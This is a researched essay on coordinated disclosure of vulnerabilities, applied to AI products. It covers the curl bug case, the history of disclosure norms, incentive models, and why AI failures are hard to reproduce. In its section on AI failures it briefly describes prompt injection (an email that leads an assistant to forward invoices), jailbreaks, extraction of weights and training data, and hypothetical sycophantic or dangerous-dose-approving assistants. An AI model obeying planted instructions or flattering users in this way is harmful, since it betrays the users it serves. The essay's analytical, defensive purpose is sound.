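# Responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities in AI systems: norms, incentives and coordination

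## What is responsible disclosure, and what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system?

Responsible disclosure is the custom by which someone who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The custom comes from software security, where the person who discovers the flaw is called the finder, and the company or project that makes or runs the product and could repair it is called the vendor. Some cases also involve a coordinator, a third party that passes reports to the affected vendors and arranges for everyone to publish together. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the organised process that puts the custom into practice.

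AI companies inherited this process from the rest of the software industry and have adapted it slowly. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Only 18% mentioned AI risks, the earliest in 2018. Whether the process suits AI products depends partly on what counts as a vulnerability, and people in the field disagree about that.

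### One ordinary bug, from report to publication

curl is a free tool for moving data over the internet, and many other programs rely on it. On 9 December 2025 someone using the name anonymous237 told the curl project about a bug through HackerOne, a website that hosts reporting programmes. Stenberg (2026), curl's maintainer, later described it on a public mailing list as a bearer token leak on a cross-protocol redirect. A bearer token is a digital pass that works for whoever holds it. If a server redirected curl from one kind of connection to another, the pass could end up with the wrong party. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, only the reporter and the project's security team can open a report at this stage.

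The next steps are much the same everywhere. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University describes them in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the field's usual handbook. The vendor quickly acknowledges the report and checks it, normally by following the reporter's steps to try to reproduce the problem. Its engineers then triage the problem, deciding how urgent it is compared with their other work. The vendor develops a fix and tells the reporter when it will be released, and the reporter may test it beforehand.

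At curl, Stenberg wrote the fix himself. The project's policy also has the team draft an advisory, which covers the problem, its impact, the affected versions and any workaround, and request a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. The curl bug became CVE-2025-14524. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that the US National Vulnerability Database takes only entries that have a CVE identifier, and that people usually take a US government instruction to patch all "known" vulnerabilities to mean the ones in that database. The staff responsible for patching can therefore overlook a bug that has no number.

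Throughout this time the bug was under embargo, the agreed period during which the parties keep a flaw from the public. On 30 December, eight days before release, the curl team told the makers of open-source operating systems so that they could prepare their own updates. Project policy allows at most seven days' notice. The corrected version, curl 8.18.0, came out on 7 January 2026, 29 days after the report, together with the advisory, curl's *CVE-2025-14524* (2026). The credits list anonymous237 as the reporter and Stenberg as the author of the patch. The team knew of no attacks that used the bug. The project also makes the original HackerOne report public on release day, as Stenberg explains on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

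Other cases take longer. SC Media (2025) reported on two bugs in sudo, the Linux tool that lets ordinary users run commands with an administrator's powers. The maintainers learned of them on 1 April 2025 and released a fix in late June. One bug scored 9.3 on the usual ten-point severity scale and the other 2.8. The firm Stratascale published its account on 30 June. The same day, the Linux distributor Ubuntu issued *USN-7604-1* (2025), a notice crediting Rich Mirch with both discoveries.

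CERT/CC acknowledges that its sequence is idealised. Vendors sometimes stop answering, and some reporters then publish on their own, though CERT/CC asks these reporters to send the vendor a draft first. Even after publication, each affected machine remains vulnerable until someone installs the update.

Many vendors now have a standing invitation to report flaws. A vulnerability disclosure programme provides a published channel and rules for reporting them but does not pay, while a bug bounty pays for valid reports. Either may include a safe harbour, which is the vendor's promise not to take legal action against finders who test in good faith and follow the rules.

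### How the custom arose

CERT/CC opened in November 1988, after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, had spread across the early internet. Researchers could report vulnerabilities privately to vendors from then on, but according to the security writer Bruce Schneier, this did not work well. In a 2007 essay defending full disclosure, Schneier recalled that researchers sent details to software companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers announced that a bug existed but withheld the details, companies dismissed it as theoretical. He wrote that companies fixed bugs only when researchers published the full details. Schneier was arguing for one side and gave no count of cases, so his history is best read as a participant's account.

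Full disclosure means publishing a flaw in detail at once, without waiting for the vendor. The best-known venue for it was Bugtraq, a public mailing list whose surviving archive goes back to at least November 1993 (*The Archeology of Safe Harbor*, disclose.io, 2026). Critics thought the practice mostly helped attackers. The security expert Marcus Ranum told a conference that it was creating "armies of script kiddies", unskilled people who run other people's attack tools (*CERT to disclose software flaws*, ZDNet, 2000). A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of vulnerabilities "information anarchy". Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, took the phrase as the start of a campaign to restrict publication.

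A compromise was already forming on Bugtraq. In *Administrivia*, a note closing another round of the debate, the list's moderator, Aleph One (1999), advised members to contact the vendor, allow one or two weeks for a reply, and post if none came. Vendors still complained that nobody had given them a chance, or that finders had broken some unwritten rule about notice. In response, rain forest puppy (2000) wrote down a rule in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* and invited others to copy it. The second version, from October 2000, gave vendors five working days to respond to the finder but set no deadline for the patch.

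*New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that, from 9 October 2000, CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, and would credit the reporter. Active attacks, or a problem that required a change to an established standard, could move the date. In its policy FAQ, CERT/CC answered the objection that silence would be better while no fix exists by saying that other people routinely discover and publish vulnerabilities, often with working attack code, before vendors have had a fair chance to act.

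A formal standard took longer to establish. In February 2002, Steve Christey of MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake submitted a "Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process" to the internet's main standards body, but the draft expired without adoption. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, followed in 2014. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for bugs in other companies' products, formalised its 90-day disclosure deadline in 2015. Schneier thought that private notice works only because researchers can still threaten to publish.

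### Why many people avoid the word "responsible"

By 2010 Wysopal himself agreed that "responsible" was "too loaded". Katie Moussouris quoted him in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), the post explaining why Microsoft was dropping the term. She wrote that most vendors used "responsible" to mean that the finder told nobody but the vendor until the vendor issued a patch. Under that definition, a vendor could take as long as it liked, and a finder who lost patience would be called irresponsible. According to CERT/CC, vendors call it irresponsible to publish a vulnerability without a patch, finders call it irresponsible to leave one unpatched, and each side judges by its own values.

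When Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", it made one substantive change, which was that finder and vendor may publish details before a fix is ready if attacks are already under way. Moussouris liked this condition because many independent observers can see whether an attack is happening, whereas nobody can observe whether a vendor is being reasonable. Microsoft conceded in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that the new policy was no great departure from the old definition, and it still held that publishing outside its guidelines put customers at needless risk. "Coordinated" is the more neutral word, but a vendor can use it to defend much the same preference about publication. People still use the two terms interchangeably in everyday speech.

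### What can go wrong in an AI product

An AI product can fail in several ways, only some of which resemble the curl bug. In the examples below, the TensorFlow bug and the research on copying models are real, and the rest are hypothetical.

Much of any AI product is conventional software, with conventional bugs. For example, the widely used machine-learning library TensorFlow had a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. The bug received an identifier, CVE-2018-10055, like any other. Spring and colleagues, several of whom worked at CERT/CC, thought the existing system could handle such cases without difficulty.

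Prompt injection has no close counterpart in the TensorFlow case. An outsider places instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email, and one message tells the assistant to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. If the assistant does so, the sender has used an account they had no access to.

A jailbreak is any input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block, such as a request worded so that a chatbot explains how to make a poison. The user is the one trying to defeat the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request.

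Extraction means getting information out of a model that the vendor meant to keep private. A chatbot might repeat a private person's home address from its training data. An attacker might also copy the model itself by obtaining or reconstructing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Spring and colleagues cite research in which attackers rebuilt a model almost exactly by sending it well-chosen queries and reading the answers, although this worked only in special cases. The makers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so attackers have no need to steal them, but the makers cannot recall or patch the downloaded copies.

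A behavioural flaw is an undesirable pattern in what a model says or does that involves no security breach. For example, an assistant might praise every business plan a user shows it, even ruinous ones. Nobody has attacked the assistant, and all of its software may be running as its engineers intended.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implied security policy. Design decisions and changes in the product's surroundings can create vulnerabilities, as can coding errors, but the policy violated must concern security. Spring and colleagues apply the same limit and exclude fairness and bias as matters of quality that practitioners do not usually treat as security questions.

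*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared AI reporting form, defines four terms. The broadest is flaw, which extends the CERT/CC definition to cover safety policies and other undesirable effects of using a system. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The definition of vulnerability opens with the same wording as that of hazard, and the paper distinguishes the two only by who uses them. Safety engineers say "hazard" and security specialists say "vulnerability".

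Other sources use these terms even more loosely. CERT/CC counts any attempted violation of a security policy as an incident, which includes a failed break-in but not an injury caused by a chatbot's unintentionally bad advice. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines "vulnerability" broadly as any weakness that someone could exploit to cause an undesired effect, such as an incorrect prediction. It also notes that there is no widely accepted standard for categorising weaknesses in AI.

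These differences affect where a finder can report a flaw. Suppose OpenAI ran a health assistant that tended to agree with whatever dose of a medicine the user suggested, and a researcher noticed this before anyone came to harm. A safety engineer would call the flaw a hazard. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting channels and recorded two for OpenAI, one for vulnerabilities and one for safety incidents. The researcher's report would fit neither category, because it would involve no attacker and no injured user. If a user then took an overdose, the same behaviour would have produced a safety incident. If the researcher showed that an outsider could trigger the bad advice by planting text on a web page, the flaw would begin to look like a vulnerability. In the same comparison, the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, accepted hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents,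 but its staff could not repair the assistant.

### Are AI vulnerabilities a new kind of thing?

Piao and colleagues describe two views of AI vulnerabilities. On the first, they are special because attackers exploit probabilistic rules that the model learned from vast amounts of data, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software line by line. On the second, what counts as a vulnerability depends on the outcome. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types text into a form and the database behind it runs the text as a command. Everybody calls this a vulnerability if it gives the attacker access to private data, so on the second view it is also a vulnerability if the attacker gets the same data through a language model.

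The outcome view has good support, some of it from the CVE catalogue's own rules. Under the version in force in 2020, an issue had to count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one, and normally should count if the body assigning CVE identifiers found that it violated the product's security policy. Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if flaws in machine-learning algorithms received CVE identifiers, and concluded that the written guidance would not need to change. MD5, an algorithm for producing digital fingerprints of files, already has a CVE identifier for a weakness in the abstract method itself, which passes to every product that uses it.

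Even a failure that seems peculiar to AI may count as a vulnerability. Allen Householder of CERT/CC has argued that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until there were aeroplanes. Similarly, Spring and colleagues write that a sticker that makes an image classifier misread a stop sign became a security matter once self-driving cars were on the road.

The case for treating AI vulnerabilities as special is stronger when a vendor has to act on a report. CERT/CC once published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, are open to inputs that force a wrong answer. Spring and colleagues noted that the notice had no CVE identifier and that most guidance on defending such systems had quickly proved inadequate. Security people distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the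 system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the damage, but a weakness that a model has learned may have no particular line of code to remove.

The outcome view also covers only some AI problems. It handles prompt injection and data extraction well, because in both an outsider gets something that a security policy should have denied them. But a jailbreak usually doesn't expose anyone's data or break into a system, and the overeager praise for bad business plans involves no attacker. To cover these cases, a vendor has to count its safety rules among the policies that a finder can show were broken, as Longpre and colleagues do with their broader term. Most vendors have not gone that far. Piao and colleagues found that disclosure policies accept breaches of traditional security goals much more consistently than jailbreaks or hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact).

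The two positions are therefore less opposed than they sound. An outcome test is a sensible way to decide whether a vendor should accept a report of prompt injection, but it does not help the vendor's engineers reproduce a failure that appears only in some conversations, or confirm that they have fixed it.

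## Why do researchers and vendors follow a norm that is rarely enforced?

Nobody could have compelled anonymous237 to report the bug to the curl project privately, or Stenberg to spend part of December fixing it. The finder could have posted the bug on social media, sold it or forgotten about it. CERT/CC presents its handbook as advice about a social process and claims no authority over how people should behave in it. It tells finders that doing nothing can be reasonable, for instance when they are busy or the product is no longer supported. Yet in CERT/CC's experience, most vendors and researchers who deal with ordinary computers and servers have made a habit of giving the vendor some time before publication.

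The usual explanation for why researchers and vendors follow the norm is reputation. The finder can embarrass the vendor, the vendor can give or withhold credit, and the two may have to deal with each other again. Software research supports this explanation reasonably well for vendors, but the evidence for finders is thinner, and some of it suggests other explanations.

### What each side gains and risks

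A finder who reports privately usually wants credit. The advisory names them, and other specialists can read it and judge how hard the bug was to find. Several credits can help a finder get a job. A vendor that remembers a careful report may also answer the finder's next one sooner. Publishing recklessly puts some of these benefits at risk, because people who had to defend their systems at short notice may resent it, and the vendor may stop cooperating.

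The vendor learns of the bug before attackers do, has time to write and test a fix, and gets some free expert work. It also earns goodwill among people likely to find its next bug. If it ignores the report, the finder can publish the bug along with the dates of every unanswered email, and customers will then learn that the product was unsafe and that the company knew.

Vendors new to this exchange often misunderstand it. CERT/CC says its conversations with them tend to repeat decades-old arguments, and it compares their reactions to the stages of grief, from denial through anger and bargaining to acceptance.

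### When does a vendor fix the bug?

A small model shows how the threat works. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a vendor has received a private report. Fixing the bug would cost it *c*, which covers the engineers' time, the testing and the delay to other work. If the vendor does nothing, the finder publishes, and the vendor may suffer a reputational loss of *R*. It suffers that loss only if outsiders believe the claim and can check it, which happens with probability *p*. A vendor that cares only about its reputation will fix the bug when

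*c* < *p* × *R*.

Let *c* be 50 and *R* be 200. If any competent programmer can reproduce the bug in five minutes, *p* might be 0.9. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 200 = 180, far more than the 50 the fix costs, so the vendor fixes the bug. If outsiders have little evidence beyond the finder's word, *p* might be 0.2, even though the bug may be just as dangerous to users. The expected loss falls to 40, and the vendor saves 10 by keeping quiet. The vendor gains from fixing the bug only when *p* is above 0.25.

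The model assumes that the finder will certainly publish. If the vendor instead puts the chance at one in four, the expected loss drops from 180 to 45 even with *p* at 0.9, and the vendor has too little at stake to fix a bug that everybody could verify. Fixed deadlines, such as CERT/CC's 45 days or Project Zero's 90, therefore matter. An organisation that announces a deadline and does not publish when it passes damages its own credibility, so vendors have good reason to expect publication.

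*R* should count only the extra damage from publication *without* a fix, because a vendor that cooperates still publishes an advisory about its own mistake, which may be embarrassing too. Vendors also care about more than reputation. Many engineers would fix a dangerous bug even if nobody could find out about it, so the model will predict too much silence from conscientious vendors.

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), an economic study of how bug bounties benefit software companies, includes in its model a cost to the vendor when a finder publishes without coordination. Bounties are valuable to vendors partly because they bring in reports that might otherwise be published first.

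### When does a finder wait?

The finder has to choose between attention now and credit later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing at once brings attention worth 60 but a loss of 30 from censure and lost cooperation, for a net gain of 30. Reporting privately takes effort worth 10 and brings credit worth 50 if the vendor fixes the bug. If the vendor does nothing, the result depends on whether the finder is free to publish later. Suppose late publication is worth 40, because the news is a little stale but nobody can call the finder reckless.

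| Finder's choice | Vendor fixes 90% of reports | Vendor fixes 50% of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 30 | 30 |
| Report, and never publish if the vendor does nothing | 35 | 15 |
| Report, and publish at a deadline if the vendor does nothing | 39 | 35 |

A finder dealing with a reliable vendor does better to wait, with or without a deadline. If the vendor fixes only half of the vulnerabilities reported to it, a finder who could never publish after waiting does better to publish at once. A deadline makes waiting the better choice here too, because the finder can publish once it passes and so gives up little. The deadline therefore makes vendors more likely to act and finders more willing to wait.

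The vendor's and finder's decisions also affect each other. If *p* falls, more vendors ignore reports, and finders who notice this expect less credit from reporting. Some will publish immediately. Others will decide that neither reporting nor publishing is worth the effort and tell nobody, which leaves users no safer.

Formal models give mixed support for delaying publication. *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (2020) summarises two results. Numerical simulations by the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues suggested that instant publication is worse for society than some delay. Nizovtsev and Thursby used game theory to show that full disclosure can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. They also thought that the pressure of instant publication might lead vendors to produce better software in the long run. Whether a particular finder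 should wait depends on the payoffs, so answering that question requires data.

### Does publication make vendors move faster?

The most direct test is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a vulnerability became public. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a bug was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the bug was public. Vendors also patched severe bugs faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies selling closed software. A second dataset gave consistent results.

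This is what the model would predict, although reputation is only one possible reason. A vendor may also hurry because publication tells attackers about the bug, which puts its customers in more danger. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, an earlier working paper by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), found that vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure but that attacks also became more frequent. The increase in attacks is the case for an embargo, since the threat of publication can hurry the vendor without informing attackers.

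*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on a blog about software engineering data, reanalyzes data from 2001 to 2003 released by the same economists. Before any adjustment, publicly disclosed bugs went unpatched for longer than privately disclosed ones. The post suggests this is because finders tend to report the most dangerous bugs privately, and vendors patch those bugs quickly either way. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concludes that private disclosure lengthens the wait for a patch by 35% on average, with increases of about 90% for mild bugs and 13% for severe ones. In an updated model, the average is 63%.

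These percentages deserve little weight. The post calls the quality of its first model "very poor", and the printed results seem to contradict its conclusion. The analysis uses a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen. A positive coefficient normally means that the event, here the patch, tends to come sooner. The post's averaged coefficient for private disclosure is positive, so on the usual reading private reports led to faster patches, which agrees with the plot.

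Even that reading would not show that publication slows vendors down. Finders who follow the norm keep a bug private until the patch is ready and publish early mainly when the vendor has stalled, so slow vendors' bugs end up in the public group. This sorting could hide a real speedup from publication. The 2010 estimate is still the best available, but its exact multiple is uncertain because it rests on bugs from the early 2000s that finders sorted in much the same way.

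Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 vulnerabilities with public exploits, meaning working attack code. They concluded that releasing an exploit before a patch exists does not make companies fix the problem more urgently, and gives criminals a head start. But the research looked at corporate networks, where the companies are mostly customers that install patches, while Arora and colleagues studied the vendors that write them. A vendor may well respond to embarrassment while its customers, who are not named in the coverage, put off the update. The Kenna findings are therefore a good reason to avoid publishing exploits early, but weak evidence against the model of the vendor.

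### How large is the reputational loss?

Share prices offer a rough measure of *R*. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) is an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. The announcements came from newspapers and from sources such as CERT/CC. On average, the vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value, or $0.86 billion, per announcement. Those averages imply a typical company worth about $140 billion, so the sample must have leaned heavily towards the largest vendors of the time.

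Share prices fell further when the vendor had no patch ready on the day of disclosure. This difference approximates the extra loss that *R* stands for, because it separates the penalty for leaving a bug open from the penalty for having one. Investors may have been reacting to expected lost sales or future attacks as well as damage to the company's reputation, but the size of the loss matters more to the vendor's decision than its source. Share prices also fell further when the bug was severe.

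More recent evidence comes from actual attacks. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) examined 54 incidents that American companies had disclosed to investors under Item 1.05, the heading for serious cybersecurity incidents. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07% over seven days, though results varied widely (the standard deviation was 9.36 percentage points). Technology companies did no worse than others, with an average fall of 2.88% against 3.25%. A break-in brings repair bills, lawsuits and interrupted business, so the 3% figure is not an estimate of what a company loses when a researcher publishes an unpatched bug, but it suggests that 0.6% is a plausible order of magnitude for that milder event.

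Most vendors have no share price that could fall when somebody publishes a bug. Some, like curl's maintainers, may still care a great deal about what other programmers think of them. Arora and colleagues found that open-source projects patched faster, which could reflect this concern for reputation (a high *R*). A simpler explanation is that open-source fixes take less work to write and release (a low *c*), and the study cannot separate the two.

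### What do finders say they want?

The best survey evidence on finders weakens the idea that they work mainly for reputation. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bounty hunters (people who report bugs to paying programmes) to list everything that mattered to them, asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. They probably recruited most of the 159 by directly messaging people with a recent public bug report.

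The researchers used the ratings to calculate a "worth" for each factor. The chance that a hunter rates one factor above another is the first factor's worth divided by the sum of both worths. Among the benefits of bounty hunting, money had the highest worth (0.191), followed by learning (0.170) and enjoyment (0.140), while altruism had a worth of 0.062. A hunter would rate money above learning only about 53% of the time, but above altruism about 75% of the time. Reputation came ninth out of ten, ahead only of T-shirts and other rewards in kind.

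This is a serious problem for any account in which finders behave well just to be admired, but less so for a broader account of credit. Hunters ranked career opportunities and membership of a community above reputation. On the platforms that host bounty programmes, they also valued invitations to private programmes fairly highly. A good reputation can help with all of these, so hunters may care little for reputation points in themselves and still rely on what a record of good reports brings them. This is an interpretation, since Akgul and colleagues did not test that link.

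The sample may also overstate the importance of payment, since people who had joined paid programmes were likely to rate it highly. An academic who needs a publication, or a programmer who stumbles on a bug at work, might answer differently. Even for bounty hunters, bounties rarely provide a full living. Of the 115 survey participants who reported their annual bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000. Eight of the 24 interviewees said that something else mattered more to them than money.

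The hunters' complaints support the part of the model in which finders respond to how vendors treat them, so a vendor that ignores reports can expect to receive fewer. Slow or missing replies ranked as the top challenge, with a worth of 0.130, followed by disappointing decisions about severity or payment at 0.120. In the listing survey, more than half of respondents named poor responsiveness unprompted when asked about the difficulties they faced and their reasons for leaving a programme. Piao and colleagues cite similar complaints from academic researchers, who have met inconsistent procedures and sometimes hostility.

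There is much less evidence on censure. Akgul and colleagues did not ask whether hunters who publish recklessly lose their standing or their access to vendors. People have tried to shame such finders, as Culp did with the phrase "information anarchy". But censure works only among people who already agree that the finder did something wrong. Bugtraq thrived for years as a place to publish without waiting, and many of its members admired the practice.

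### Were money and the law doing the work all along?

A sceptic might argue that payment and legal risk sustain the norm, rather than reputation. On this view, finders report bugs because vendors pay them and keep quiet because vendors can sue them. The norm would then collapse without bounties and the threat of lawsuits, and goodwill would explain very little.

Payment matters. It topped the hunters' list of benefits, and Piao and colleagues cite research showing that bounties increase the number of reports, often for less than a vendor would spend on finding the bugs itself. But many vendors offer no bounty, and CERT/CC had been passing reports to vendors for seven years when Netscape launched the first well-known bounty in 1995. Akgul and colleagues counted about 3,300 programmes worldwide on the two largest bounty platforms, compared with more than 70,000 software publishers and custom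 programming firms in the United States. These figures exaggerate the gap, because some large companies run their own programmes and the vendors with bounties probably receive a large share of all reports. Still, someone who finds a bug in a randomly chosen product will usually have no prospect of being paid for it.

A bounty also doesn't explain why the vendor then repairs the product. After paying for the report, the vendor could leave the bug unfixed. It still needs a reason to spend *c* on the repair, and if the bounty's rules forbid publication, the finder can no longer give it one.

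A threat to sue can stop a finder from publishing, but it gives them no reason to tell the vendor, because someone afraid of a lawsuit is safest telling nobody. When companies in the 1990s answered private reports with legal threats, as Schneier recalled, they punished finders for following the norm.

The bounty hunters surveyed ranked legal threats second from last among the sixteen challenges, with a worth of 0.028, yet they ranked safe harbour, the promise not to sue, as the fourth most valued benefit of bounty hunting and the fifth most important factor in choosing a programme. These hunters probably feel little fear because they work under such promises. People whom the law had scared off altogether would not have appeared in the survey, and Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part but could not. The low ranking is therefore weak evidence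 of how legal threats affect finders outside these programmes.

Law can also put pressure on vendors, and here the sceptic has better evidence. In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) modelled how long vendors took to issue patches, using the National Vulnerability Database, US government records and vendors' websites. They found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. In the model, a legal penalty raises the cost of doing nothing, and it may do so even when *p* is low, provided that a regulator can inspect what outsiders cannot.

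Reputation has never sustained the norm by itself. Payments bring in more reports, and safe harbour removes one reason for researchers to stay silent. But neither explains why some researchers report without pay, or why patching jumps after publication. Vendors respond to public exposure, and the custom of delaying publication gives them a chance to act first. AI vendors add their own payments, secrecy agreements and legal terms, which can strengthen or undermine the custom.

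### Five conditions the norm depends on

The model and the evidence suggest that the norm depends on five conditions being met: people agree on what counts as a bug, others can check the claim, the vendor can afford the fix, the bug stays secret during the embargo, and an audience can see who behaved well. Ordinary software meets these conditions often enough for the norm to survive.

People must first agree that there is a flaw, because *R* is close to zero if the audience thinks the product is working properly. Suppose a finder shows that an app sends its users' locations to advertisers. Everyone may accept the facts and still disagree about whether this is a flaw or the business model. Bounty programmes try to settle such questions in advance by publishing a scope, the list of products and bug types they will accept. Bounty hunters ranked scope as the most important factor in choosing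 a programme, above the reward. Unclear scope was their third-biggest challenge, just behind disappointing responses.

*p* stays high when others can check the claim. The usual proof is a set of steps that reproduce the failure on another machine. A journalist can then ask an independent expert to confirm the story, and the vendor cannot dismiss it as theoretical. An AI failure may appear in one conversation and not in the next, which is one reason *p* tends to be lower for AI products.

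The threat of publication works only if the fix is cheap enough. CERT/CC notes that companies running software on their own servers can often repair it for most customers quickly, while the maker of an internet-connected device may have to update its firmware (the built-in software) or even replace the device. If the invented *c* of 50 rose to 250, no value of *p* would make the vendor act, since *R* is only 200. The finder could publish a reproducible bug and only warn users, who might struggle to act on the warning. CERT/CC drew controversy in 2004 just for advising people to use a different browser, and it points out that switching cars would be harder. A weakness that an AI model has learned can also be expensive to remove, so *c* may rise just as *p* falls.

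Secrecy protects both sides during the embargo. If the bug leaks, attackers gain the time meant for the vendor, and the finder may lose the credit. Rediscovery has a similar effect. Bounty programmes normally pay only one person for each bug, and hunters listed duplicate reports among their challenges. Telling more people makes a leak more likely, particularly if some of them profit from the information. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* summarises work by Kannan and Telang, who compared a public coordinator like CERT/CC with commercial brokers that sell early knowledge of vulnerabilities to subscribers. They found that the brokers' incentive to leak can leave society worse off. When a leak seems likely, the finder has less reason to wait and the vendor has less reason to trust the finder.

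The last condition is an audience that can tell careful behaviour from careless. In ordinary software, much of the record eventually becomes public. Advisories name the finder, and some projects, like curl, also publish the original report. Of the 24 bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 18 said they learned from published reports and 10 said the reports helped them judge a programme. One said they checked how the company had spoken to the researcher. Two thought a programme's published reports advertised it. A vendor that keeps every report confidential loses this advertising, but it also avoids the criticism that a public record of ignored emails would bring.

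## Why are AI failures hard to reproduce and fix?

A curl developer who repeats the steps in a bug report, on the same version and with the same settings, normally gets the same result. If not, something in the set-up must differ, and the developer can look for it. With an AI product, the same steps can give different results for half a dozen reasons, most of which the finder cannot see. Outsiders who cannot repeat a failure have little reason to believe it is real, which lowers *p* in the earlier model of when a vendor fixes a bug.

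Suppose the health assistant described earlier approves a dangerous dose of a medicine in 2% of conversations. A finder sees this once and sends the vendor a screenshot. An engineer types in the same question and gets a sensible warning. The different result may be due to chance, or the engineer may have tested a slightly different product.

### Where the variation comes from

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the model scores every token it could write next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often low-scoring tokens come up. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula for the probability of token *i*, where *z* is a token's score, *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over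 all tokens *j*:

P(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose the assistant can answer only "yes" or "no" to a dangerous dose, and "no" scores 3.9 points higher. At a temperature of 1, it says "yes" 2% of the time. At 0.5, it says "yes" 0.04% of the time, or in about one conversation in 2,400. A finder and an engineer testing at different temperatures could therefore disagree in good faith about whether there is a problem.

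The same question can get different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. This happens because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders gives two different totals in BF16, a compact number format that many AI systems use. The order can change with the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests that the server handles together, so other users' requests can alter an answer.

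These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" was more likely by 0.01 percentage points, and the answers diverged from there. The researchers ran four small open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For the least stable model, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of only 30 competition maths problems, and 1.04 points on the larger MATH500. With the more precise FP32 format, it fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500.

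Rounding probably has little effect on a rare failure that depends on a single word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it barely affected tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. But a long answer has many points where the leading words are almost equally likely, and a different choice at any one of them can change the rest of the answer. Vendors can remove this source of variation when they investigate a report. *CoRun* (2026) lists several existing systems that make a model's output repeatable by processing each request in the same way regardless of what else the server is doing.

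Updates are harder for a finder to deal with because the product itself has changed. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints (addresses where programs send requests to a particular model) at ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They flagged a change only when these probabilities shifted far more than usual for that endpoint, and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

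The risk varied widely between providers. Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models hosted by other companies, and the researchers detected none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed. The method works only on endpoints that return token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, though either could explain why a failure that a finder saw last month has disappeared.

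Over a longer period, the provider may withdraw the model entirely. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models whether to invest in a startup, keeping the pitch the same and varying only the founder's name and university. A year after the September 2025 tests, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the route used for testing. The fourth had the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about a fifth smaller. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but gave less than they had promised in both cases that Facchini could check.

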